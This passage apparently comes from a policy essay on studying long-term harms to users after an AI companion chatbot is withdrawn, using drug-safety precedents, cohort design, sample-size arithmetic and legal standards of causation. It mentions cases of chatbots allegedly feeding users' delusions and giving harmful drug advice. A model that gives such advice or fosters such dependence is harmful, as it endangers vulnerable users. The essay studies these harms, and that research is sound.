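In Britain, doctors treated at least 1,848 people with growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of cadavers. Some of them are still under observation in a national cohort for prion diseases. *Iatrogenic Alzheimer's disease in recipients of cadaveric pituitary-derived growth hormone* (Banerjee, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes eight people whom the national clinic saw between 2017 and 2022. None had CJD. Five had dementia that began between the ages of 38 and 55, three to four decades after treatment, and the researchers concluded that contaminated hormone had probably transmitted Alzheimer's pathology. Part of the evidence came from earlier work in which the team found amyloid-beta (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease) in archived vials of the hormone and used them to transmit the pathology to mice. The team could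 do this only because the vials were not thrown away in 1985, which is also a good argument for keeping a retired model's weights.

Nath, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for an association*, argued that none of the eight cases was definitely symptomatic Alzheimer's disease. Several patients had had brain tumours, surgery or radiotherapy in childhood, and none had convincing, extensive deposits of tau, the other protein that defines the disease. In reply, Banerjee, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *High-Level Alzheimer Disease Neuropathological Change Following Iatrogenic Exposure*, reported the post-mortem of another recipient, who died at 57 with the highest grade of Alzheimer's changes, including widespread tau. This answers the objection about tau for one man, but it doesn't prove that the hormone caused his disease.

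The clinic received 14 new referrals in a year, but publicity about the first paper may have prompted some of them. A few dementia cases are harder to interpret than a few CJD cases, because CJD is so rare in young people that three deaths were enough to stop the programme. Depression and anxiety are much more common than either disease, so a chatbot cohort without a comparison group would be nearly useless.

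#### How long these examples justify watching

DES changed tissue that was still forming, and the prions stayed in the body and multiplied. Nobody has shown that conversation with a chatbot has a comparable lasting effect, so neither example is a reason to follow chatbot users for 50 years.

For the daughters of women who took DES, exposure ended at birth, but infertility could become apparent only once they tried to have children. A chatbot might similarly affect how a teenager later copes with living alone, a first serious relationship or a first job, none of which can be observed at 14. The yearly contact planned for the invented chatbot ends when its youngest users turn 18, which is too early to detect such effects. At the last contact, the custodian should therefore ask participants for permission to check their health records until they are 25. This would need no further questionnaires,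 and an authority could stop the checks if the first five years gave no cause for concern.

### What researchers have measured in AI users

Most studies of chatbot users last only weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which 183 people spent ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant overall difference to their social lives. The same paper discusses earlier work, including a three-week study, a five-week study in which 89 people used popular chatbots socially, and a four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants. In that last trial, people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But everyone was assigned to some form of ChatGPT, so Fang and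 colleagues couldn't tell whether the changes in loneliness over the four weeks would have happened anyway.

One study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), lasted about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of them (37.1%) answered the second survey. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots. They are the nearest thing to a cohort of former users, but they had stopped individually, not because a service closed.

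Health records allow a longer look back. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots may have harmed them, for example by feeding their delusions. This is a minimum, since doctors rarely ask about chatbots and may not write down the answer. The psychiatrists also couldn't calculate a risk because they didn't know how many of the patients used chatbots.

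#### People who lost a companion

Research on users who lost a companion chatbot relies mostly on what they chose to say soon afterwards. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which people who depended emotionally on the companion app Replika reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. When another app, Soulmate, shut down in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some grieved as they would for a person, while others hardly minded. Some rebuilt their companion on a different service.

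These studies show that some people suffer when a companion disappears. They don't show what proportion do, because people who post or answer a survey about a loss are probably those who felt it most. They also don't show how long the distress lasted, because nobody measured the same users before the closure and again a year later.

#### Doctors who lost an AI assistant

The best measurements of what happens after people lose an AI system come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The clinics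 were still using AI for other patients, so any loss of skill happened during use, not after a withdrawal. The later patients may also have been healthier, which would lower the detection rate.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) deliberately withdrew an AI system. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

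| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. However, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to judge them individually. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better.

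The Polish and Norwegian results are both compatible with a modest loss of skill, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Polish estimate was imprecise, and the Norwegian one does not rule out a small decline among experienced doctors. The Norwegian study is the better model for studying AI systems in the workplace because it measured the same people before they had the system and after they lost it.

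### A cohort for the invented chatbot

The custodian that holds the archive should also run the cohort, with researchers who have no tie to the provider. It should invite a random sample of users, with extra places for minors and heavy users. The size of the cohort would depend on how rare a harm the study must detect.

#### Joining while the app is open

Ideally, the provider would start recruiting for the cohort at launch. A first survey in the final month would include distress about the closure, so the custodian couldn't tell how people felt before they heard the news. The provider also couldn't honestly invite people to a long study of the app while hiding that it was about to close. If it did not recruit earlier, it should announce the closure and the study together and ask participants to recall their health before the announcement, accepting that they may remember it badly.

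The custodian would then question participants on the last day, after two weeks, six weeks and six months, and at each yearly contact. If there is no urgent danger, the provider could also close the app in two stages, with a randomly chosen half of the participants losing access four weeks before the rest. Comparing the two halves during those weeks would isolate the effect of losing the chatbot fairly well.

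#### Consent

Participants should be able to consent separately to questionnaires, analysis of their usage records, linkage to health records, and linkage to school records. If the custodian asked for a single consent covering everything, it would lose people who are willing to answer questions but not to share their medical records.

Minors are harder to enroll. As with the archive, a parent would have to agree and the young person would choose again at 18, but a 15-year-old who hid the chatbot from her parents may refuse to join if they have to be told. An ethics committee could allow older teenagers to answer an anonymous questionnaire without a parent's consent, though the custodian could not link their answers to other records or follow them over time.

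#### Whom to compare them with

Former users can be compared with people of the same age, sex and region who never used the chatbot, but it may be difficult to find people who have used no companion chatbot. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one. If the comparison group used other companion chatbots, the study would measure how much worse the withdrawn chatbot was than its competitors and would miss any harm common to all of them.

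The provider may already have a better comparison group, because software companies often test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. Suppose the provider once ran a three-month test in which half its users had a version that remembered earlier conversations and the other half had a version that did not. Because the groups were chosen at random, if the first group is more often depressed two years later, the memory feature is a likely cause. Researchers used the Chicago trial of DES in this way. Doctors had designed it to find out whether the drug prevented miscarriages, and more than 20 years later researchers used its lists to compare the groups for a harm that nobody had suspected. The provider should therefore record in each user's file which tests they were part of. These tests only compare versions of the chatbot, so they cannot show whether using it is more harmful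 than not using it.

#### What to measure

Williams and Scurrell propose several measures for different ages, including session length, how long people take to leave a conversation, and the ratio of time with AI to time with people. The custodian could take the first two from usage records, which are more reliable than memory.

| What | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hours per week, late-night use, time taken to leave a conversation | Usage records |
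| Versions used and tests the user was part of | Usage records |
| Loneliness, mood, eating, time with friends | Questionnaire |
| Use of other chatbots since the closure | Questionnaire |
| Diagnoses, hospital admissions, prescriptions, deaths | Health records |
| Attendance and exam results | School records |

The custodian should publish its choice of two or three main outcomes before looking at any results. If it tested 20 outcomes at the usual statistical threshold, one would probably look harmful by chance. It should also record benefits, because some lonely users may have been better off with the chatbot.

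Former users are easiest to link to their health records in countries such as Denmark, where every resident has a personal number that hospitals use. Elsewhere the custodian would have to match names and birth dates, and would miss some people. Health records also cover the years before the chatbot existed, which a questionnaire at closure cannot do reliably.

### Why a cohort could still give the wrong answer

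#### Heavy users were different to begin with

Heavy use can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause, so the custodian should compare each person's health with their health before they joined. Suppose health records show that 12% of heavy users had a diagnosis of depression before they joined, against 6% of the comparison group. If the figures are 18% and 12% five years later, both groups rose by six points and there is little sign that the chatbot had an effect. If the figure for heavy users had instead risen to 24%, there would be good reason to suspect the chatbot.

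Even then, a bereavement, a move to a new school or some other event at about the time the heavy users started chatting might explain both the chatting and the depression. The questionnaire should ask about such events.

#### People move to another chatbot

Many former users will replace the chatbot within weeks. If one of them is depressed two years later, the new chatbot may be the cause. Excluding everyone who switched would be a mistake, because people who switch are probably the most attached and so the most likely to have been harmed. The custodian should keep everyone in the main analysis and use the yearly question about other chatbots for a second analysis. In the Character.AI study, the researchers ran a similar check with only the 331 people who still used chatbots, and the findings were consistent.

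#### The worst affected leave

Dropout can make a harmful chatbot look harmless. Suppose a study enrolls 1,000 former users and a comparison group of 1,000 other people, and 10% of the former users and 7% of the comparison group become depressed. After five years, 60% of the comparison group, depressed or not, and 60% of the healthy former users still answer the questionnaire. Only 30% of the depressed former users do, perhaps because it reminds them of the chatbot.

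| | Former users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, in truth | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| Depressed and still answering | 30 | 42 |
| Not depressed and still answering | 540 | 558 |
| Depression rate among those answering | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The chatbot now appears to protect people. If depressed people in both groups had dropped out at the higher rate, the two figures would be 5.3% and 3.6%. Both would be too low, but the ratio between them would still be about right. Dropout distorts the comparison most when it differs between the groups, so the custodian should monitor it in both from the start.

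The Character.AI study corrected for dropout by using the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return, then adjusting the results accordingly. Such corrections rely on assumptions about the missing people that the data can't fully test. Nearly 63% were missing, and keeping more participants would have been better than relying on a correction.

For the chatbot, each participant should name a relative or friend who will know her new address if she moves, and the custodian should offer anyone who misses a questionnaire a two-minute version by telephone. People who stop answering have not necessarily withdrawn their consent. If they agreed to linkage at the start and have not revoked it, the custodian can keep checking their health records to find out whether they are sicker than those who reply. It must delete the link for anyone who asks to leave altogether.

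## Detecting harms that are late, small and widely spread

Even a cohort that lost nobody could miss a small harm. If 1% of people a year develop some common problem, such as depression, and the invented chatbot raised this to 1.1% among its million former users, they would have 11,000 new cases a year instead of 10,000. In a country with 50 million adults, about 500,000 people a year develop the problem anyway, so 1,000 extra cases would raise the national count by 0.2%. Chance alone makes that count vary by about 700 (the square root of 500,000), and a change in how doctors diagnose depression could move it much further.

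Doctors would not notice the rise either. About one person in 50 would be a former user, so a family doctor with 2,000 patients would have about 40 of them and would see one extra case every 25 years.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. These are common among the older people who take painkillers, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested whether British family doctors' records could have revealed the danger sooner. The link became statistically significant two or three years after launch, depending on the method, while Merck took more than five years to withdraw the drug.

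### How many people a study needs

To compare the rate of a problem in two groups, researchers can work out the number of people they need in each group, *n*, from a standard formula:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the groups do not differ. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 1% and 1.1%, the squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0208 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so each group needs about 163,000 people.

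With groups of that size, researchers would expect 1,630 cases among people who never used the chatbot and 1,793 among former users, a gap of 163. Chance typically shifts the gap by about 58 in either direction, so it must exceed about 114 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 163, a study will find a significant difference about four times in five.

| Rate in unexposed group | Rate in exposed group | People needed in each group |
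|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 420 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 637,000 |

The last row assumes that only half of the "exposed" group used the chatbot. Some people open an account and never return, and researchers without usage records might have to guess from age or region who was a user. The group's rate falls to 1.05%, which halves the difference between the groups and roughly quadruples the number of people needed, to about 640,000. With accurate usage records, a study could therefore need several hundred thousand fewer people.

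A cohort of 10,000 former users and 10,000 others would have only about one chance in ten of detecting the rise to 1.1%. If researchers could link all million users to their health records and compare them with another million people, the expected gap of 1,000 cases would be about seven times the usual chance variation, and so much easier to detect. But a large sample does not remove bias. If users were lonelier than other people to begin with, and for that reason 10% more likely to become depressed with or without the chatbot, the same gap would appear in the records.

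A harm that is small on average can also be large for a few people. Suppose the chatbot quadrupled the risk for one user in 30 and did nothing to the rest. The average would still be 1.1%, but a study that compared the affected users with similar people would need only about 420 in each group. Before looking at the data, researchers should choose their main outcomes and name the groups they suspect are at higher risk, such as 14-year-olds or people who chatted late at night.

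### When nobody has fallen ill yet

Under the rule of three, researchers who follow *n* people and find no case of an illness can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If none of 10,000 former users had developed a rare psychosis, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000, so there could still be up to 300 cases among a million former users.

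The rule of three assumes that the people followed are typical, that somebody would have recognised a case, and that enough time has passed. Pituitary growth hormone shows how badly the rule can mislead when too little time has passed. None of the roughly 7,700 American recipients developed symptoms of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease within ten years of starting treatment. At that point the rule would have put the risk below about 1 in 2,600, but the disease has so far affected about 1 in 210 recipients.

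### Rofecoxib after the last dose

Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of evidence from a trial called APPROVe, which also shows how to measure risk after a product is withdrawn. Researchers gave 2,587 patients either rofecoxib or a placebo to find out whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. They had planned to record side effects during treatment and for 14 days afterwards, but when they stopped the treatment early, in 2004, they decided to try to follow everyone for at least another year.

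New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported early results from a year in which nobody in a rofecoxib trial was taking the drug. The patients who had taken it had 28 heart problems and the placebo group had 16. The cardiologist Steven Nissen said he had always assumed that the risk would end when treatment stopped.

*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, was more cautious. It reported that 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke, or died from a related or unknown cause, during or after treatment. The increase in the first year after treatment was not statistically significant on its own, although the ratio between the groups changed little over time. Robert Bresalier, one of the researchers, told HealthDay that the risk seemed to fall back towards normal after about a year (*Vioxx's Heart Risk Lingered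 Long After Use Ended*, 2008).

A second trial supports a lasting risk. *Cardiovascular risk of rofecoxib persists after discontinuation* (BMJ, 2011) reports 22 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 723 patients who had stopped taking rofecoxib, against six among 728 who had stopped taking a placebo. Among older people in Quebec, however, the risk of a heart attack seemed to return to normal between 8 and 30 days after the last dose. Both findings could be right, because many of the Quebec patients had taken rofecoxib only briefly, whereas APPROVe patients were meant to take it for three years. The most plausible reading is that the risk lasts about a year after long use, but the numbers behind it are small.

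Researchers could study this period in APPROVe because they still had two randomly assigned groups and could follow up most of the participants (84% for heart problems, 95% for deaths). A chatbot provider has something similar if it kept the lists of who was assigned to each version in its old tests. But even with 2,587 participants and a drug that nearly doubled the risk, APPROVe recorded only 44 events in the relevant year. A study of a chatbot with a weaker effect would need far more people.

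### What a retirement date can reveal

Without a randomised trial, researchers can look for a natural experiment, an event that changes who is exposed for reasons unrelated to their health. A retirement date can serve as one because the company chooses it, and users lose the product on the same day whether they are well or ill.

When people choose to stop using a product, it is hard to tell whether stopping harmed them. *Increased risk of cardiovascular events and death in the initial phase* describes a trial of two gout drugs in which the yearly rate of serious heart problems was 3.1 per 100 patients during treatment and 6.7 after they stopped. Losing the drug may have harmed the patients, or they may have stopped because they were already getting ill. The second explanation is much weaker when a company closes a service for everyone, though it still applies to people who left before the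 closure.

#### Before and after, with a comparison group

The basic method is to measure the same outcome in former users and a comparison group before and after the closure. Suppose that 12 in every 1,000 users started treatment for depression in the last year of the chatbot and 11 in the year after it. In the comparison group, the rate rose from 10 to 10.5. The users' rate fell by 1 while the other group's rose by 0.5, so the closure seems to have prevented 1.5 cases per 1,000. The calculation assumes that the users' rate would also have risen by 0.5 if the chatbot had stayed open, which researchers can partly check by comparing the two groups' trends in earlier years.

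The method detects only harm that fades when use ends. If the chatbot had caused lasting depression, the users' rate might not fall, and investigators could wrongly conclude that the chatbot was harmless. For lasting harm, it is better to compare rates before and after the launch. Distress at losing the chatbot would also raise the rate just as the effects of using it wore off, and the two could cancel out.

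People also replace withdrawn products with similar ones. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* found that 189 women in its sample switched to a similar painkiller within 100 days of rofecoxib's withdrawal, so it would have been wrong to count them as unexposed from then on.

Changes in record-keeping can reverse a result. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how American researchers tested a new monitoring system on an old whooping-cough vaccine that they knew caused more seizures than its replacement. The old vaccine appeared safer because clinics had become better at recording seizures by the time the newer one was in use. Similarly, if doctors start asking every teenager about chatbots in the year a chatbot closes, its former users will seem to get worse.

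*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of this method to AI companions. The researchers collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities about particular AI products, covering 19 occasions when a company shut down, removed or restricted a companion. They compared the 90 days before each event with the 14 days after, and used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in mood. On average, the odds that software classed a post as anxious rose by 10% after an event. The odds for suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the plausible range for that estimate included no change.

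This is the broadest evidence so far that losing a companion distresses people, but it measures posts, and the share of distressed posts can rise because contented users stop posting. Do and colleagues also required visible user complaints before including most events short of a full loss of access, which probably makes the average look worse than a typical change. Fourteen days is too short to detect late harm.

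#### Different dates for different people

If a company withdraws a system in stages, the people who still have it can serve as the comparison group. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs for seven weeks after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for everyone else. In principle, researchers could have compared the two groups during those weeks, but people who use a model for office work differ from people who confide in it.

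A rule based on age would allow a fairer comparison. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s chat freely with its characters, one of the events that Do and colleagues list. Researchers could compare users just under 18, who lost access, with those just over 18, who kept it. The two groups should otherwise be almost alike. The comparison assumes that users gave their true ages, and many probably didn't.

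Staged withdrawals give misleading evidence when the order of withdrawal depends on how much harm has occurred in each place. If a provider withdraws a system first from the country where regulators have received the most complaints, that country may improve afterwards simply because it had an unusually bad year before the withdrawal.

#### More use, more harm

If a chatbot causes harm, people who used it more should usually be worse off. But illness also leads people to use chatbots heavily, which weakens this test. Comparing each person with themselves at different times avoids some of this problem. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared patients' use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods, which mostly cancelled out factors such as smoking habits. They found that the risk was 83% higher during use, but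 18% higher when they compared different people.

A custodian could do the same with a retired chatbot's usage records, for instance by checking whether people chatted more in the fortnight before a hospital admission than in other fortnights. The method assumes that the harm follows quickly and that each person's use varies over time. It fails if people turn to the chatbot because a crisis has already begun, so the custodian would need to know when the first symptoms appeared.

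The absence of a dose-response pattern doesn't show that a product is safe. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found almost the same increase in risk at low doses (19%) and high doses (17%), whereas earlier studies had found a much larger risk at high doses.

#### Outcomes the product could not affect

Researchers can check a result against a negative control, an outcome that the product could not plausibly have caused. If former users have 10% more depression than the comparison group and also 10% more appendicitis, the two groups probably differ in some way other than chatbot use.

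Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, looked for this kind of harm from the drug rofecoxib. At two Boston hospitals, the rate of admissions for heart attacks was 18.5% higher while the drug was on the market than before or after. An alarm set to give a false alert about once every 50 months would have gone off eight months after launch, and the excess disappeared within a month of the withdrawal. Admissions for appendicitis, for one kind of swollen artery, and for pneumonia and influenza did not follow the same pattern.

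The timing matches closely, but rofecoxib probably caused only part of the rise. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and its competitor celecoxib in 2001, enough to keep about 4.4 million people on one of the drugs all year if each prescription lasted a month. If 1% of them would normally have had a heart attack that year and the drugs doubled everyone's risk, there would have been 44,000 extra cases, or about 4% of the nearly one million hospital admissions for heart attacks a year. Cardiologists also adopted a broader definition of a heart attack in 2000, which may account for some of the remaining rise but not for the fall after the withdrawal. A comparison with appendicitis could not have revealed this problem, because the new definition affected only heart attacks.

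A negative control has to share the suspected bias. Suppose worried parents take former users to the doctor more often, and doctors find more depression as a result. Appendicitis sends almost everyone to hospital, so its rate would stay the same and give false reassurance. Hay fever, which many people never mention to a doctor, would be a better check. *Negative controls* adds that two biases can cancel out in the control, which makes a flawed study look sound.

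#### Looking every year without false alarms

Researchers who monitor for harm test the same question repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If they test the accumulating data once a year for five years at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test will wrongly signal harm is about 14%. To prevent this, they can limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% in advance and decide how much of that 5% each test may use, a method called alpha spending.

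In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) give a small example from vaccine safety. They count illnesses in the 28 days after vaccination and in the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, about a third of the illnesses should fall in the first period. Suppose four illnesses have occurred by the first test. That test signals harm only if all four fell in the first 28 days, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. The second test, after three more illnesses, signals harm if at least five of the seven fell in the first period. The chance of a false alarm across both tests is 4.9%.

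The custodian of the chatbot could use the same design to look for end-of-use harm, comparing crisis admissions in the four weeks after the closure with those in the following eight weeks. This comparison would miss distress that lasted for months, because the distress would be present in both periods.

Silva and Maro are mainly concerned about later corrections to the data. If one of the four early illnesses turned out to belong to the later period, the signal would have relied on three out of four, which happens by chance 11% of the time. They propose deciding beforehand how many such corrections to expect and setting stricter limits. However, alpha spending does not correct for bias, and a comparison that is biased every year will eventually signal harm.

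Few AI providers test this way even while a system is running. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose testing whether a model still performs well, which is no longer useful once the model is switched off, but their demand for stated error rates applies equally to monitoring its former users.

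### Stopping and restarting

Doctors can test whether a drug is causing a patient's symptoms by stopping it and seeing whether the symptoms fade (a dechallenge). If the drug is important enough to justify the risk, they may restart it and see whether the symptoms return (a rechallenge). *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence of cause in drug safety. Fading symptoms are weaker evidence, because many illnesses come and go on their own.

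Even a rechallenge, in which a patient takes a suspected drug again, can mislead. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression lifted after they stopped a diabetes drug and returned at a higher dose after they restarted it. The amount of the drug in the body halves about every week, so roughly a quarter remained after the two-week break, and the patient's doctors treated the result only as supporting evidence. *Correlation versus Causation?*, on the painkiller flupirtine, reports that liver problems returned or worsened in 13 of 14 people who took it again. Most had restarted it without supervision, and people who restarted without trouble had little reason to report it.

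GPT-4o was removed in August 2025, brought back, and retired in February 2026. Measuring the same people throughout could have produced good evidence about end-of-use harm. If a user's distress rose after the removal, eased when the model came back and rose again after the retirement, losing the model would be a likely cause. Instead, researchers mostly have online posts to study. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that in the first 48 hours after the August removal, 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones expressed attachment to the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign to save it, roughly 15% of which concerned users' experiences with the model. Neither figure is a rate of harm, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it.

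The sequence was much less suited to showing whether using GPT-4o made people ill. The August gap lasted only days, too short for depression or a delusion to clear. Users could talk to GPT-5 in the meantime, and those who returned to GPT-4o chose to do so and paid for it. The February retirement came with two weeks' notice and heavy publicity, and took effect the day before Valentine's Day, which could itself affect how lonely people felt.

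A better comparison may still be possible because free ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o in August, while subscribers could use it for another six months. OpenAI could identify people who used the model heavily before August and compare those who were already subscribers with those who were not, leaving out anyone who subscribed to get it back. With users' consent, independent researchers could link both groups to health records. Subscribers are probably richer and more attached to the product, so the researchers would need to compare how each group changed over time and check a negative control.

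### A thousand extra cases and no names

Suppose several good studies agree that the chatbot raised the rate of depression from 1% to 1.1%. Of the 11,000 former users who became depressed in a year, 10,000 would have done so anyway and 1,000 would not. The studies can't identify the 1,000. If all 11,000 were alike in every other respect, the chance that the chatbot caused any one person's depression would be one in 11.

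Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product causes harm in a population, from specific causation, whether it harmed a particular person. Epidemiology mainly answers the first question, as *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains to American judges. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. A typical claimant can show this with statistics alone only if the product more than doubled the risk.

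A product may have caused a person's illness even if it less than doubled the risk. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, on a South Korean smoking case, treats the probability of causation calculated from the increase in risk as a lower bound, to be weighed with everything else known about the person. The figure can be too low because an exposure may bring forward an illness that would have come later. If the chatbot made 5,000 people ill three years early, a study that counted cases over ten years might find no increase, even though all of them were harmed.

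Other evidence can change the probability that the chatbot caused a particular person's harm. If she belonged to the one-in-30 group whose risk had quadrupled, that probability would be 75%. Health records might show that she was well until she started using the chatbot, and the logs might show what it told her. The parents of Sam Nelson, for example, rely on the drug advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave him, not on how often it harmed other users.

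### How much evidence is enough

The right amount of evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A judge quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) wrote that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", while a court needs a probability above 50%. The authority overseeing a withdrawn AI system could apply this principle to its three main decisions.

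| Decision | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new study | A few serious reports that nobody can explain otherwise, or a dangerous reply that testers can reproduce with the saved model | Money and some loss of privacy |
| Warn former users | A serious harm that is plausible and supported by two kinds of evidence, and a useful step people can take | Needless fear |
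| Compensate one person | A better than even chance that the system caused or hastened the injury | Paying the wrong person, or leaving an injured one unpaid |

Starting a study requires the least evidence, because its purpose is to gather more. The custodian should first calculate the sample size needed to detect the suspected harm. If a planned survey of 2,000 people has almost no chance of detecting it, a negative result would be worse than no result, because the provider could cite it as proof of safety.

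A warning should rest on two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Two surveys of Reddit posts would share a bias, but a rise in crisis admissions after the closure and a reproducible fault in the saved model would not. The authority should not wait for statistical significance if people are in danger and the advice is easy to follow, such as telling users who stopped their medicine on the chatbot's advice to call a doctor. A rise in average risk from 1% to 1.1% would not justify an alarming letter to a million people. Instead, the custodian should publish the finding, look for the users who bear most of the risk, and write to them.

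Most of the 11,000 people would get no compensation through the courts, including nearly all of the 1,000 whom the chatbot harmed. A compensation scheme could instead pay each of the 11,000 people one-eleventh of their loss, which would cost the same as paying 1,000 people in full if their losses were similar. But the scheme would pay 10,000 people whom the chatbot had not made ill, and those it had harmed would receive only 9% of what they lost.

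## Who pays, and what happens when the company is gone

Almost all the work planned for the invented chatbot, from the archive to the yearly questionnaires, costs money after the provider has stopped earning any from the product. The table compares five ways to pay for this work.

| Who pays | Enough money? | Independent of the company? | Quick to start? | Survives bankruptcy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
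| The company, for its own study | Depends on the company's effort | No | Yes, if a regulator orders it early | No |
| All sellers, through a levy or fee | Usually | Mostly, if a public body collects it | Yes, once the levy exists | Yes |
| The company, through a court settlement | Sometimes more than enough | Yes, if a court supervises | No | Yes, once the company has paid |
| The company, in advance | Only if somebody checks the sum | Yes, if an outsider holds it | Yes | Yes, unless it is only the company's own promise |
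| Taxpayers | Depends on the budget | Yes | Often slow | Yes |

### The company pays for its own study

A regulator can order a manufacturer to study its own product while the product is still on sale, and this takes little public money. But a manufacturer has little to gain from searching more thoroughly for harm that it caused. Bayer, which paid for the Essure study, recruited far fewer women than planned and lost touch with half of them.

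Williams and Scurrell argue that AI developers cannot evaluate themselves adequately. Companies design their tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and the first tests they postpone are those for slow harms that are hard to attribute. They point to financial auditing, where the law requires an outsider to check a company's accounts. But the company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from the energy company in 2000, a year before Enron collapsed and its accounts proved badly misleading. Hiring an outside evaluator therefore isn't enough if the evaluator's next contract depends on the company.

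### All sellers pay a levy

Companies that sell artificial joints in Australia fund the country's joint registry through a levy. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2026), 40 companies owed a total of A$3.57 million for 2025–26. The registry's tasks include monitoring implants after a recall. A company that withdraws its only implant, or goes bankrupt, stops paying, but the other companies' payments keep the registry running. They may resent paying to monitor a failed competitor's product, but the levy would also fund monitoring of their own products if they went out of business.

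The levy's cap is a design fault that an AI levy should avoid. Companies pay according to their sales, but the law caps the charge at A$5,000 a year for each device. By 2025–26, 22 of the 40 companies had devices at the cap, and smaller companies had to make up the difference. The government has proposed removing the cap, but this needs new legislation and is unlikely to happen before the levy of November 2027.

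Britain funded its National Joint Registry by charging implant sellers, then switched to charging hospitals. Until March 2014, sellers paid £20 per joint, which raised £3.38 million in the final year, according to the registry's *Annual progress*. Since then, hospitals have paid a subscription based on the number of operations they report. The registry reported that the change made it cheaper for the National Health Service, which makes sense only if sellers had been adding the levy to the price of their implants. Chatbot companies would probably pass a levy on to users in the same way.

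#### Drug fees in the United States

American drug companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply for approval and another each year for every approved product. The annual fee for fiscal year 2027 is $416,857 per product (RAPS, *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). In fiscal year 2025 the agency collected $1.458 billion, and fees covered 77% of its spending on the programme they support (FDA, *Financial Report to Congress*). The FDA can use this money to monitor drugs after approval, including through Sentinel, its network for analysing health records.

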